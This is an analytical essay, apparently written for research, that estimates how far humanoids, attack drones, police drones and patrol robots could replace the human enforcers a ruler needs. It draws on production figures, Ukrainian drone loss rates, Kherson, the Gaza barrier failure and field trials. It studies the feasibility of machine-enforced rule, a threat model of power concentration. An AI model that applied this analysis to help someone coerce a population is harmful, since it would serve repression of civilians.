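Chinese companies make nearly all humanoids. Barclays put their share of the 2025 market at about 85%, according to Fortune. For the first half of 2026, IDC estimated 95% and Smart Analytics Global estimated over 97%. IDC also estimated that Chinese customers bought 78% of the robots, a figure sometimes cited as China's share of the market.

If Chinese companies made 95% of the humanoid robots and customers in China bought 78%, as IDC reports, then at least 17%, or about 4,000 robots in six months, went from Chinese makers to buyers abroad. Rulers of other countries can therefore buy humanoids, but for now they would have to share this supply with foreign universities, shops and factories.

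American companies make far fewer humanoids. All US makers together sold fewer than 500 in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace. For the same year, Omdia counted a few hundred or fewer each for Tesla and Figure AI, two of the best-known American makers. Smart Analytics Global reports that all companies outside China together shipped fewer than 600 in the first half of 2026. Tesla may have built more than these counts show, since robots that a company keeps for its own factories may not be counted as shipments.

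A ruler outside China who tried to build his own robots would probably still need Chinese parts. Vision of Humanity reports that China makes 90 to 98% of the permanent magnets used in drone motors and in actuators, the powered joints that move a robot's limbs. China has also tightened export controls on rare earth minerals since 2025. Military robots use the same kinds of batteries, sensors and actuators as civilian ones, so a separate military factory would not avoid the problem. A ruler who imported finished machines would depend on the supplier for spare parts and new robots.

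### What buyers do with humanoids

Most humanoids do not yet do the kind of work that people are paid for. Counterpoint found that entertainment, research and data production accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. In data production, companies record robots performing tasks and use the recordings to train AI models. Another 19% went to service and guidance, such as helping customers in shops. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots worldwide.

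IDC also found that laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and data centres took most shipments in that period, about 69%, down from 83.8% a year earlier. Smart Analytics Global, however, attributes more than 70% to industrial and commercial uses, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Counterpoint's categories for service, manufacturing and logistics add up to only 37%, so Counterpoint and Smart Analytics must classify about a third of all humanoids differently. For example, one firm may count a robot rented out to dance at a shopping centre as commercial, while the other counts it as entertainment.

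Practical use is growing. AgiBot has more than 300 robots performing and giving tours at a theme park in southern China and 100 working as shopping guides in ASDA stores, according to Gasgoo's *IDC: AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). One of its models also inspects tablets on a production line in Nanchang. Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the market's growth in the third quarter. Robots in these jobs gain experience of moving among people, which a patrol robot would need, but theme park work gives them little practice with people who try to push them over or run away.

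Humanoid robots in factories are still mostly at the trial stage. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that carmakers were testing them in single or double digits per plant. The IFR says many humanoids still need a remote operator. These save a ruler very little labour, because each robot on duty needs a person to steer it. Robots that run on their own software are still unreliable at unfamiliar jobs. According to Vision of Humanity, Stanford University researchers found that AI-powered robots fail at nine in ten everyday tasks.

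## Wartime evidence: drone output, losses and crews

The war in Ukraine is the best-documented case of states mass-producing machines to apply force and using them daily for years. Most are FPV ("first-person view") drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera and usually crashes into the target, where they explode. The war provides real figures on how fast output can grow and how quickly machines get used up in a hostile environment. It is much weaker evidence of how many machines could do the work of one enforcer, because these drones kill soldiers and do not police a population.

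### Ukrainian output since 2022

Ukraine made very few drones in the first year of the full-scale invasion. By July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky had put output at 10 million a year and set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Plans to Double Drone Production to 20M Per Year*).

| Year | Main estimate | Other counts | Doubling time since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
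| 2022 | 3,000–5,000 | 1,200 | – |
| 2023 | 800,000 | 300,000; 600,000 | under 2 months |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | 1.7 million | 8 months |
| 2025 | at least 4 million | over 4.5 million (forecast) | 14 months |
| 2026 | about 10 million | 8–9 million (FPV drones only) | 9 months |

The main estimates for 2023 to 2025 come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). The 2022 estimate comes from a study by the Kyiv School of Economics and the defence technology group Brave1, described in Kabachynskyi's *Ukraine Now Set to Produce 4 Million Drones Annually*. That study counted only 300,000 drones in 2023, while Georgetown Security Studies Review gives 600,000 small drones for that year. The counts of 1,200 and 1.7 million come from the research group StateWatch. According to Interfax-Ukraine (2025), they leave out drones ordered by charities, army units and city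 councils. The 2025 forecast is from the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw (OSW, 2025).

Between 2023 and 2026, output in the main series grew 12.5-fold, doubling about every ten months on average. Starting from the lowest count for 2023 would shorten the doubling time to seven months. The first year's growth rate means little because production started from almost nothing. The same caution applies to the recent growth in humanoid shipments.

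The 2026 figure is partly a forecast. In January, a deputy defence minister announced a plan for 7 million drones, and in June Zelensky expected about 10 million by the end of the year, according to Костенко's (2026) *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*. In late November, Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated that Ukraine would make 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026, according to РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*. His estimate excludes bombers, winged drones and interceptors, so it is consistent with a total of about 10 million, but he may have started from the president's number instead of making his own count.

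Procurement figures offer a rough check on Firsov's estimate. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the defence ministry's purchasing agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025. The agency supplied 2.4 million FPV drones in 2025, according to ArmyInform's *By the end of this year, the Armed Forces of Ukraine* (2025). If the same ratio held for FPV drones over the whole year, the agency would supply about 8.9 million in 2026, close to that estimate.

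The headline, however, wrongly reports a 370% jump in production. The figure rose to 3.7 times its earlier level, which is an increase of 270%, and it measures one agency's deliveries, not the country's production. If the agency took over purchases that charities and army units used to make, its deliveries would grow faster than the country's output.

### Why output could grow so fast

An FPV drone is simple enough for amateurs to build. Michigan Public (2024) reported that ordinary citizens were making them alongside private companies, the government and the army, and quoted an appeal for people to assemble drones in their kitchens. Many small firms also entered the industry. OSW counts 41 new companies in 2022, 132 in 2023, 183 in 2024 and 107 in the first four months of 2025.

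Ukraine and Russia both buy cheap, mass-produced Chinese components (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*), so the assemblers did not have to wait for anyone to build a parts industry. The ten-month doubling time therefore applies to assembling a simple product from parts that another country already makes in huge numbers. A ruler who wanted humanoids would also have to expand the supply of precision gearboxes and joints.

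A lack of money has limited Ukraine's drone output at least as much as a lack of factory space. In October 2024, Zelensky said that the country could make 4 million drones a year, but it made about 2.2 million that year. By January 2026, the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) put capacity for FPV drones alone at more than 8 million. Zelensky's plan to reach 20 million depends on foreign support, and Udinmwen (2026), in *'More than any other country in the world'*, reports a Ukrainian claim that allied money could raise output above 30 million. Ukraine's record since 2023 makes these targets more plausible than they sound, but its claimed capacity in 2024 was almost twice its actual output.

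### Long-range drones and ground robots

Ukraine has far fewer of the larger drones that fly deep into Russia. In late August 2026, Zelensky said the country was averaging 300 a day and aimed for 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Militarnyi treats the 300 as daily production, but Zelensky may have meant launches. The French analyst Clément Molin had found in April that Ukraine was launching an average of 237 a day. Either way, 300 a day is about 110,000 a year, or roughly 1% of Ukraine's drones.

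Ground robots are scarcer still. The army received nearly 15,000 in 2025, according to ArmyInform. It received 3 million FPV drones that year. Most of the ground robots carry ammunition and supplies or bring back the wounded. Even if each could do the work of one enforcer, 15,000 would be only a sixteenth of the 240,000 needed in the low case for a country of 80 million. If deliveries doubled every ten months, as Ukraine's total drone output has since 2023, they would reach 240,000 a year in a little over three years.

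### Russian output

Russia's growth looks similar, but each side has reasons to exaggerate it. Denis Manturov, a first deputy prime minister, said that Russian factories could make more than 15,000 FPV drones a day, a number that had taken them a month in 2023. That rate implies almost 5.5 million a year. The partisan Russian site vg-news.ru relays his statement in *Запад напуган объемом выпуска российских FPV-дронов по 15 000 аппаратов в день*. In *Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes a deputy defence minister on the increase in deliveries.

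Ukraine's General Staff gives a higher number for Russia than Manturov did. It says Russia plans more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than in 2025, according to РБК-Україна. Growth from about 4 million to 7 million would mean a doubling time of about 15 months. *20 миллионов дронов* (Билык, 2026) reports that Andrius Kubilius, the European Union's defence commissioner, has warned that Russia plans to use 20 million drones in 2027. That would require much faster growth than the General Staff's figures show. Kubilius gave the warning while the EU was preparing to fund more weapons for Ukraine.

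A single material can slow drone production. Russia's long-range Geran drones, which derive from the Iranian Shahed, need carbon fibre for their bodies. Ukraine estimates that Russia can make more than 36,000 Gerans a year, according to *Росія планує різко збільшити виробництво ударних дронів* (2026), a summary of a Politico investigation. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that leaked documents from Rosatom, the state nuclear company, describe an expanded carbon fibre plant that could add 28,000 drone bodies a year by 2029, a 78% increase. If Russia had no other way to increase output, Geran production would take about three and a half years to double. FPV drone production has doubled several times in the same length of time.

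### The American attempt to catch up

The United States has more money than Ukraine but does not let its armed forces buy Chinese drone parts. Its main effort to mass-produce small attack drones, the Drone Dominance Program, aims to acquire more than 200,000 by 2027. The Pentagon tests competing models in rounds called Gauntlets and orders from the winners (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*).

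| Stage of the programme | Drones |
|---|---|
| Overall target by 2027 | more than 200,000 |
| First-round orders, as officials announced them | about 30,000 |
| First-round orders on the public tracker, August 2026 | 22,320 |
| Deliveries by 25 August 2026 | 13,440 |
| Planned second-round orders | about 60,000 |

The contracts called for full delivery within four and a half months. After more than five months, the companies had delivered 60% of the drones on the tracker, and only three of the 11 had finished, according to Roblin. Several companies' deliveries were still awaiting inspection, so the army had formally accepted fewer than 13,440. In June, Neros had shipped 2,400 drones and all the other companies together had shipped 560, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

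Roblin blames a shortage of motors, batteries, chips, sensors and other parts from permitted suppliers. Officials expected the shortage and used the orders partly to encourage American companies to make the parts, so later rounds may go faster. But Ukraine makes about 27,000 drones a day, so the first five months of American deliveries equal half a day of Ukrainian output.

Headline totals can also obscure what a programme delivers. The Pentagon announced that it had sent more than 25,000 unmanned and counter-drone systems to US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, in 2026. More than 24,000 were counter-drone systems and only about 1,300 were attack drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026).

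Access to Chinese parts may therefore matter more to a ruler than wealth. A ruler who can buy them could assemble millions of simple attack drones within a few years. Otherwise, the ruler would first have to build a parts industry or find another supplier.

### How quickly the drones disappear

Ukraine now makes about as many drones in a year as the 10 million that Dario Amodei imagined under one leader's command. It has far fewer at any one time, because an FPV drone normally makes one flight. If units use the average drone a month after delivery, an output of 8.5 million a year sustains a stock of about 700,000, which would be gone in weeks if factories stopped. That stock is a twelfth of yearly output, whereas the fleet in the hospital example levelled off at twice yearly output because only half the robots broke each year.

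Most of these flights fail. In 2025, video confirmed 819,737 successful strikes by Ukrainian FPV and bomber drones, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). That is about 27 strikes for every 100 of the 3 million FPV drones delivered that year. The true rate for FPV drones is probably lower, because the count includes strikes by bombers, which can return to strike again. But some drones delivered in 2025 were still in storage at the end of the year and some strikes left no video, which would push the rate up. The defence ministry's bonus programme also rewards units for confirmed hits, which gives crews a reason to claim as many as they can.

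Other evidence points to a similar rate. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the pilots' skill. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak veteran who served in a drone unit in the Donbas, wrote in War on the Rocks in 2025 that 43% of his unit's flights hit their target. The rate fell to between 20 and 30% when he included missions the unit called off because of weather, faults or jamming (radio interference that cuts the link between pilot and drone).

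Enemy action causes only some of the failures. In the first Gauntlet, on an American test range, 24% of the drones flew 10 km. In the second round, about half a year later, all 11 models that took the long-distance test reached 15 km. Reliability can improve quickly, so one year's failure rate may be a poor guide to the next year's.

Even a successful strike does not always put a soldier out of action. The defence ministry says that drone pilots killed or seriously injured more than 240,000 Russian soldiers in 2025, which works out at about 12 FPV drones per casualty. Pilots aimed many of those drones at vehicles, guns and shelters, so this is not the number needed to hit one person, but it shows why armies order drones by the million.

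### The people behind each drone

Ukraine still needs soldiers even with its drones. An FPV crew usually includes a pilot, someone who prepares the drones and attaches the explosives, and often a navigator who watches the view from a separate reconnaissance drone. Others repair drones, drive supplies forward and adapt the radios when the enemy jams a frequency. Ukraine created a separate branch for drones in June 2024, according to OSW. Its commander, Robert Brovdi, has said it makes up about 2% of the armed forces and accounts for about a third of the targets they destroy. In forces of around 900,000, that is fewer than 20,000 people, but ordinary brigades also have their own drone units.

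To estimate roughly how much labour a constant presence in the air would take, suppose that Ukraine flies 8.5 million FPV drones a year, each flight lasts 20 minutes, and a crew of three makes ten flights a day. The number of drones comes from the output estimates for 2026, and the other numbers are assumptions.

- Ukraine would fly about 23,000 drones a day, which would take about 2,300 crews, or 7,000 people, before counting anyone's rest days or support staff.
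- About 320 drones would be in the air at an average moment.
- Each drone in the air would therefore occupy more than 20 people.

By comparison, staffing a police post around the clock takes about five people. Reusable drones that fly for hours and need less preparation would do much better than FPV drones. But a ruler who bought today's FPV drones would depend on pilots and technicians instead of riflemen.

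The drones are also concentrated along a narrow strip of land. If the front is about 1,200 km long, the 3 million FPV drones of 2025 work out to 2,500 per kilometre, or seven a day. The 8.5 million of 2026 would be about 19 per kilometre a day. Covering 100,000 km of a country's roads at the 2026 density would take about 700 million drones a year. No ruler would need to attack every road this heavily, but drones' effect in the war comes partly from this concentration.

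These averages assume that soldiers use most of what the ministry delivers, which may not be true. In October 2025, OSW estimated that a single brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month, according to Euromaidan Press. Deliveries in 2025 averaged 250,000 a month, enough for 500 brigades at 500 drones each, and Ukraine has far fewer brigades than that. Specialised drone units probably use far more than an ordinary brigade, but some drones may also go into storage, become obsolete or fail before launch.

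### Stopping movement without holding ground

Drones have made it extremely dangerous to move near the front. According to OSW, Ukraine has planned a "kill zone" 10 to 15 km deep in which drones would stop all enemy activity. Firsov says that brigade and battalion commanders watch on screens who is moving where, and that FPV drones can catch almost anyone they find. He says Russian assault groups had 30 to 50 men early in the war and now have two to four.

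The same account shows the limits of this power. Russian soldiers keep coming in smaller groups, and Firsov says that only infantry can take territory. If a ruler used drones to enforce a ban on gatherings, people might likewise stop crossing open squares and start meeting in twos and threes indoors, where an FPV drone is of little use. The drones would prevent a demonstration, but someone would still have to enter the buildings to find out what people were planning.

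Machines have taken prisoners at least once. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and explosive-carrying ground robots, which then guided them to Ukrainian lines. No Ukrainian infantry took part in the attack. The soldiers complied to avoid being blown up, and people took charge of them when they arrived. Some arrests could work the same way if a ruler were willing to kill anyone who ran. But machines that can only threaten to blow people up cannot search a flat for a printing press, pick one suspect out of a family or restrain a drunk without killing him.

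Drones are even less able to administer occupied territory. An occupying army needs people to collect taxes, register residents, run courts and keep the water on. Drones help by protecting the officials and soldiers who do this work, and by watching places those people cannot visit every day.

### Kherson

Russia's drone attacks on civilians around Kherson, in southern Ukraine, are the closest case to using small drones to coerce a population. Russian troops left the city and the rest of the right bank of the Dnipro in November 2022. From July 2024, Russian drone units across the river repeatedly attacked residents. The UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported in May 2025 that the attacks had killed almost 150 civilians and injured hundreds more, along more than 100 km of the river. The pilots could see their targets on camera and struck people on foot, on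 bicycles, in cars and in ambulances.

The commission concluded that the attacks spread terror and amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. In October 2025, it extended its findings to about 300 km of the right bank in three provinces and added the crime of forcible transfer. Thousands of people had fled, and some places were almost empty.

The drone attacks therefore drove residents out of Kherson but did not bring those who stayed under Russian authority. Ukraine continued to govern Kherson during the period that the commission studied. Russia may never have wanted the residents to obey. It had no officials on the right bank to tell them what to do, so they could become safer only by leaving. A ruler with local police or informants could use the same threat to demand something specific, such as an end to a strike, and might get a different response.

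Emptying a district might suit a ruler who faces a revolt in one town. It would be useless against a general strike, because he needs the strikers back at work and they can't do their jobs if they have been driven out. Even a few hundred deaths can terrorise a region, so the number of attack drones needed to frighten people may be quite small. Kherson provides no estimate of the number needed to govern them.

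### Differences between war and policing

A ruler would probably lose machines more slowly than the wartime figures suggest. Russian soldiers jam drones, shoot at them and launch interceptors, and most protesters can do none of this. A police drone would normally carry a camera and return to its charger, so it could last for months or years. Wartime hit rates are also of little use for policing, since they measure whether a drone reached a target and exploded, not whether it helped a regime fine a shopkeeper or question a student.

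In other ways, the war makes the task look easier than it would be. Soldiers near the front can treat almost anyone who moves on the other side as an enemy. Police have to find one offender among thousands of people who have done nothing, and a mistake can lead more people to protest. An army can also leave the kill zone empty of civilians, while a ruler needs shops, schools and factories to stay open in the areas his machines monitor.

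Ukraine also had public support. Volunteers raised money for drones, citizens assembled them at home, and foreign governments paid for many more. Workers might be less willing to build machines for use against their neighbours, and a ruler who relied on them would risk strikes and sabotage. He could avoid some of that risk by buying finished drones abroad, as long as the supplier kept selling.

Software may eventually replace the pilots. Powers reports that Britain has signed an agreement giving its companies access to Ukrainian battlefield data to develop AI-controlled drone swarms. One person might then direct many drones, which would sharply reduce the crews in the calculation above. People or other machines would still have to charge the batteries, attach the explosives, clear the jams and carry new drones forward.

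## Field cases: patrol robots, police drones and automated borders

Governments have also given machines peacetime work that guards and police used to do, at borders, in cities and in car parks. These cases are better evidence of the replacement ratio than the war in Ukraine, because most involve ordinary guarding and policing. Machines that watch and raise the alarm have saved some labour, but people still do almost everything that follows an alarm. A government that keeps too few people at a border can lose control of it within hours, as Israel did in 2023.

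### Israel's barrier around Gaza

In 2014, Hamas, the armed group that governed the Gaza Strip, used tunnels to surprise Israeli troops. Israel announced plans for a new barrier in 2016, according to Middle East Eye, and finished it in December 2021 after building for three and a half years. At least five years therefore passed between the decision and a working system. *Israel completes 'iron wall' underground Gaza barrier* (2021) reports that the barrier was 65 km long and had an underground wall, a fence more than 6 metres high and hundreds of cameras, radars and other sensors. Lookouts could also fire some machine guns by remote control.

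The army's own inquiries, published in February 2025, found that it had stationed fewer troops along the border because it trusted the barrier, according to Zitun, in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*. Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology* reports that the army stopped posting soldiers at border communities, reduced its units in the area and relied on cameras instead. When Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, only 671 soldiers were available to respond, according to Ynetnews' *What we've learned*. That is about ten per kilometre of border. Ynetnews' *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* reports that the watchtowers at the Nahal Oz base were empty and their machine guns were in storage. The attack came on a Saturday, and the army let about half of the base's combat troops go home at weekends.

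The army's worst-case plan assumed about 70 attackers. The opening assault alone involved 1,175, and about 5,000 crossed the border that day. According to the Middle East Institute, a research organisation in Washington, Hamas reportedly began by using small drones to drop explosives on the generators of communications towers and on some of the remote-controlled guns. Snipers fired at cameras, and jamming cut off an army headquarters. Officers in the command bunker knew about only 55% of what was happening. The attackers took the Nahal Oz base within half an hour. In all, they killed more than 1,160 people that day. At least one remote-controlled gun still worked. Ynetnews' *IDF probe reveals heroic last stand against elite Hamas terrorists* describes how a lookout used it to kill attackers who were escaping in a stolen Humvee.

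Better sensors might not have prevented the disaster. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, found that border lookouts and junior analysts had noticed Hamas preparing a large attack and warned their superiors, who ignored them. The shortage of troops was only one of several causes. According to JNS, an army panel led by retired general Sami Turgeman named six main causes in November 2025, with failures of intelligence, assumptions and operations at the top of the list. Hamas might have overrun even a larger force that was not expecting an attack, though such a force would have had a better chance.

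Officials disagree about how automated the barrier was. According to The Jerusalem Post, one officer told the Israeli news channel N12 that two robots patrolled it when journalists came and otherwise did nothing. Another said that the fence could delay attackers by 15 minutes at most. Most of the estimated budget of 5 billion shekels was spent on the underground part of the barrier, and the fence that Hamas broke through cost 122 million shekels. The defence ministry replied that the sensors had given early warning, and that it had built the fence to stop infiltrators, not a mass breach with explosives. On either account, soldiers still had to stop anyone who got through, and a 15-minute delay helps only if enough of them can arrive in that time.

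Sensors also create work for those soldiers. The State Comptroller of Israel's *The Operational Routine in Border Protection Within the Northern Command* (2025) describes surprise inspections of eight army posts on Israel's northern border in July 2023. The inspectors found that the fence set off as many as ten alarms a night, and that soldiers had to go out and check each one. The comptroller warned that frequent false alarms could make the soldiers less alert. A ruler who covered a whole country in sensors would have the same problem on a much larger scale, unless software could dismiss most of the false alarms.

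Israel is still using this approach. It has begun building a barrier of about 500 km with sensors, radars and cameras along its eastern border, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Construction on Eastern Border Security Barrier Begins*.

### South Korea's northern border

South Korea plans the largest replacement of human guards among these cases. In April 2026, Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back said that the army would reduce the troops at guard posts near the border with North Korea from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040. AI-enabled surveillance systems would do much of the watching, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Low birth rates leave the army with fewer recruits each year, and Ahn called it "physically impossible" to keep lining the fence with soldiers.

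The border is about 250 km long, so the plan would reduce the guard from 88 soldiers per kilometre to 24. That is still more than twice the density that Israel had available around Gaza on 7 October, though the comparison is rough because the Korean numbers include soldiers who are asleep or off shift. Ahn's plan would also keep a large army behind the guards, with 350,000 combat troops in 2040, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Gyu-baek*. The government therefore wants fewer people watching the fence but still expects to send soldiers if somebody crosses it.

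Some of the labour would move elsewhere. The ministry wants about 50,000 technical personnel who can operate advanced weapons, according to The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* (2026). That is about three times the 16,000 border guards whose posts would go, though the technical personnel would serve the whole military. The reform also transfers coastal surveillance to the Coast Guard and more rear-base guarding to contractors. Both transfers reduce the army's headcount without replacing anyone with a machine.

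South Korea also plans to buy about 60,000 military drones by 2029, including around 11,000 in 2026, and to train 500,000 "drone warriors", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SKorea Says to Train 500,000 'Drone Warriors' to Counter NKorea*. That is about eight trained people per drone. Most would be ordinary soldiers who learn to use a drone as a second weapon, so the programme would equip soldiers rather than replace them.

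The border plan would take 14 years, even though South Korea is rich and has a large electronics industry. Ahn promised to phase in the cuts and told the public not to fear them "tomorrow", according to TASS's *South Korea to pivot to AI border surveillance amid baby shortage*. The pace probably depends on the falling number of recruits as much as on technology, so it does not show how fast a government in a hurry could move. But the ministry also has far too few GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and no data centre to house more, according to Asia Business Daily. A ruler who planned to automate surveillance would need time to build data centres as well as robots.

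### American police drones

In the United States, police use drones to reach emergencies before officers do. A department keeps the drones in docks on rooftops around a city, and when someone calls for help, an operator in a control room launches the nearest one. The drone sends back video, which sometimes shows that no officer needs to come. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder* says that specialised operators control and monitor the flights, and that automatic dispatch is the next step.

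| Police department | Calls or flights | Share that needed no officer on the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, six-month trial | 3,000 flights | 10% |
| Chula Vista, California, about eight years | over 25,000 calls | 19% |
| Fresno, California, first weeks or months | 275 calls | about 20% |
| Pearland, Texas | – | 24–25% |
| Lakewood, Colorado, first 26 weeks | over 1,500 calls | 41% |

The Los Angeles figures come from NationGraph's *A Police Drone Can Reach a 911 Call in 64 Seconds*, the Chula Vista figures from DroneXL (2026) and the Fresno figures from Police1. A former officer who started Pearland's programme gave the Pearland figure in the FAA's *Drone Debrief*. The highest share, for Lakewood, comes from Skydio, a drone maker that uses the result to advertise its products.

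These percentages overstate the effect on police work as a whole, because they cover only the calls to which a department sent a drone. They also give little indication of how much work each call would have taken. In Chula Vista, which has the longest record, drones spared patrol officers 4,629 calls over about eight years. If each call would have taken two officers an hour each, the drones saved about 9,300 hours of work, or 1,160 a year, which is about two-thirds of one officer's working time. The drones probably saved more, since they also arrived first at 17,170 calls, after an average of 97 seconds, and officers who know what is happening can finish sooner. But the pilots' hours offset part of the saving.

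A larger programme could save more. If drones cleared a fifth of all calls in the invented country of 80 million, and answering calls took up half of police time, they would save a tenth of police work. That is equivalent to 24,000 of the 240,000 enforcers in the low case, before subtracting any drone pilots.

The number of pilots depends on the rules as well as the technology. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, used to require people on the ground to keep the drone in sight, but now lets many departments fly without them. A department still needs someone at the controls, and covering all hours takes about five people, so a small programme could employ more people than it freed. If one pilot could supervise ten drones, or software flew the routine missions, the balance would change quickly.

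Drones themselves are plentiful. Las Vegas has the largest police drone fleet in the United States, with 75 drones on 13 rooftops, and they made 10,000 flights in 2025, according to NationGraph. Each drone flew about once every three days on average, so the city could handle many more calls with its current fleet. Fairfax County, Virginia, plans 18 docks, each with a drone that can fly up to 2 miles away, according to FFXnow's *Fairfax County police report early success with drone as first responder program* (2026). At that range, about 4,000 docks could cover 100,000 square kilometres of towns and suburbs, allowing for some overlap. Even with several drones at each dock, a country would need a tiny fraction of the 16 million drones that factories made in 2025.

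For years, paperwork delayed these drone programmes more than manufacturing did. From 2018 to 2024, the FAA approved just 50 of them, and each approval took 11 months or more. It simplified the process in spring 2025 and cut the average wait to a week, according to NationGraph. By February 2026, more than 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies had permission, according to EFF, a digital rights group, though some may not have started flying. A ruler who controls the regulator could remove the approval delay at once.

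### Patrol robots in garages and stations

Ground robots have done worse. In July 2025, police in Dublin, Ohio, sent a person-sized wheeled robot covered in cameras to patrol a parking garage. When the city ended the trial in May 2026, the robot had not identified any crimes, issued any tickets or helped with any arrests, according to *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* (Vugrincic, 2026). A city spokeswoman said the robot "did not fully meet our operational needs". Dublin had planned to pay $238,440 for two robots over two years, but the second never went into service, partly because of infrastructure limits at the park it was supposed to patrol, according to Fox News' *Cyber expert says 'Robo-Cops' are a reality that 'could' happen*.

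The trial cost $67,548 after a refund, or about $10 an hour if the robot had been on duty day and night. An American security guard earns about $40,000 a year, or roughly $23 for each hour worked, so the robot would have been cheaper if it had done a guard's job. The trial led to no arrests, but the garage may have had no crime to find, or the visible camera may have put thieves off. The city measured nothing else, so nobody can tell whether the robot deterred anyone.

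New York tried a robot from the same maker in the Times Square subway station in late 2023. Mayor Eric Adams praised its price of $9 an hour, but Sommerfeldt reported in *NYPD 'robocop' no longer patrolling following end of pilot program* that two police officers had to accompany it at all times, apparently to stop people from vandalising it. The trial therefore tied up two officers without replacing any. Adams said the escort would end with the trial, but the city put the robot in storage after two months.

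Proof News, a nonprofit news site, found at least 21 deployments of security robots in the United States since 2015, and at least 13 of them had ended, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. At San Antonio's airport, a robot had trouble navigating and did not respond efficiently to a door alarm. Knightscope, which made the robots in Dublin, New York and San Antonio, has since bought a company that supplies human guards and plans to sell guards and robots together.

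But 13 out of 21 is not a failure rate, because the reporters searched news articles and contacted contract holders, and the press is more likely to cover a launch or an embarrassing cancellation than a warehouse that renews its contract every year. Some trials also ended for reasons unrelated to the machines. Salem, Oregon, stopped using three robots in a parking garage because it had no more money for them. Complaints about the garage have since fallen sharply, though police cannot tell whether the robots or new traffic-calming measures caused the drop. New York's police returned a robot dog in 2021 after a public outcry, which a dictator might ignore.

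### Humanoids on China's border with Vietnam

In November 2025, the Chinese company UBTECH won a contract worth 264 million yuan, about $37 million, in Fangchenggang, a city in the Guangxi region, which borders Vietnam. ForkLog, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the deal was to supply humanoid robots to border checkpoints. Their duties would include guiding travellers, managing crowds, helping with patrols, inspections and moving goods.

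KrASIA's *UBTech lands major contract* instead describes the same contract as an order for a robot data collection and testing centre and an AI education project. The two accounts are compatible, because ForkLog names a humanoid robotics centre in the city as the customer, and the centre could lend some of its robots to the checkpoints. But they suggest that much of the money went into training robots rather than guarding the border. UBTECH had won another contract in Guangxi a month earlier, worth 126 million yuan, also for a data collection and testing centre, according to TechNode's *UBTECH's Walker series humanoid robot orders exceed 630 million yuan in 2025* (2025).

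The number of robots at the border must be small. Based on figures in the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026), UBTECH's average price in 2025 was about 760,000 yuan per full-size humanoid. At that price, the whole contract would buy about 350. The real number is probably lower because the money also has to pay for the centre and the education project.

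UBTECH said in January 2026 that the Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to MERICS's *UBTech*, a commentary from a German research institute that studies China. If the same held for checkpoint work, 350 robots would do the work of at most 175 people over the same hours. They could make up the difference by working longer shifts, since the Walker S2 can change its own battery. UBTECH scheduled the first deliveries for December, only about a month after the deal, whereas Israel's barrier took more than five years.

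The duties ForkLog lists suit a machine that people are willing to obey. A traveller crossing a border will usually join the queue a robot points to, because an officer further along can turn him back.

### Arrests and crowds

People cooperate less with a machine when no person is there to back it up. In Tempe, Arizona, a security robot ordered a bystander to leave the premises, and a video of him outwitting it aired on a television comedy show, according to 404 Media. The robot had cameras and a loudspeaker but no way to make him leave. An unarmed human guard can at least block a door or take someone by the arm, and people know that the police may come.

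The American drone programmes work because officers follow the drones to the scene. In Fairfax County, a man allegedly threatened people with a baseball bat, and a drone kept him in view while officers planned their approach. They then took him into custody. Chula Vista's drones played a part in 4,138 arrests, about one for every six calls they attended. Good video may also let a department send two officers instead of six. For a ruler, sending fewer officers could matter more than the calls that drones resolve alone, because he would need fewer loyal people for each arrest.

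Crowds are even harder for machines to control. The remote-controlled guns around Gaza could kill people who approached the fence, but clearing a square without a massacre requires pushing, blocking and detaining people. Machines did not do that on their own in any of these cases.

Every machine here also worked alongside people who could take over, so the cases show only how much labour machines save on the easiest part of the job. A drone that clears a fifth of its calls probably clears the simplest fifth, such as false alarms or cars that have already driven away. The remaining calls require someone to knock on the door, and a ruler could not assume that buying five times as many drones would handle them too.

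## Studies of whether surveillance technology reduces police numbers

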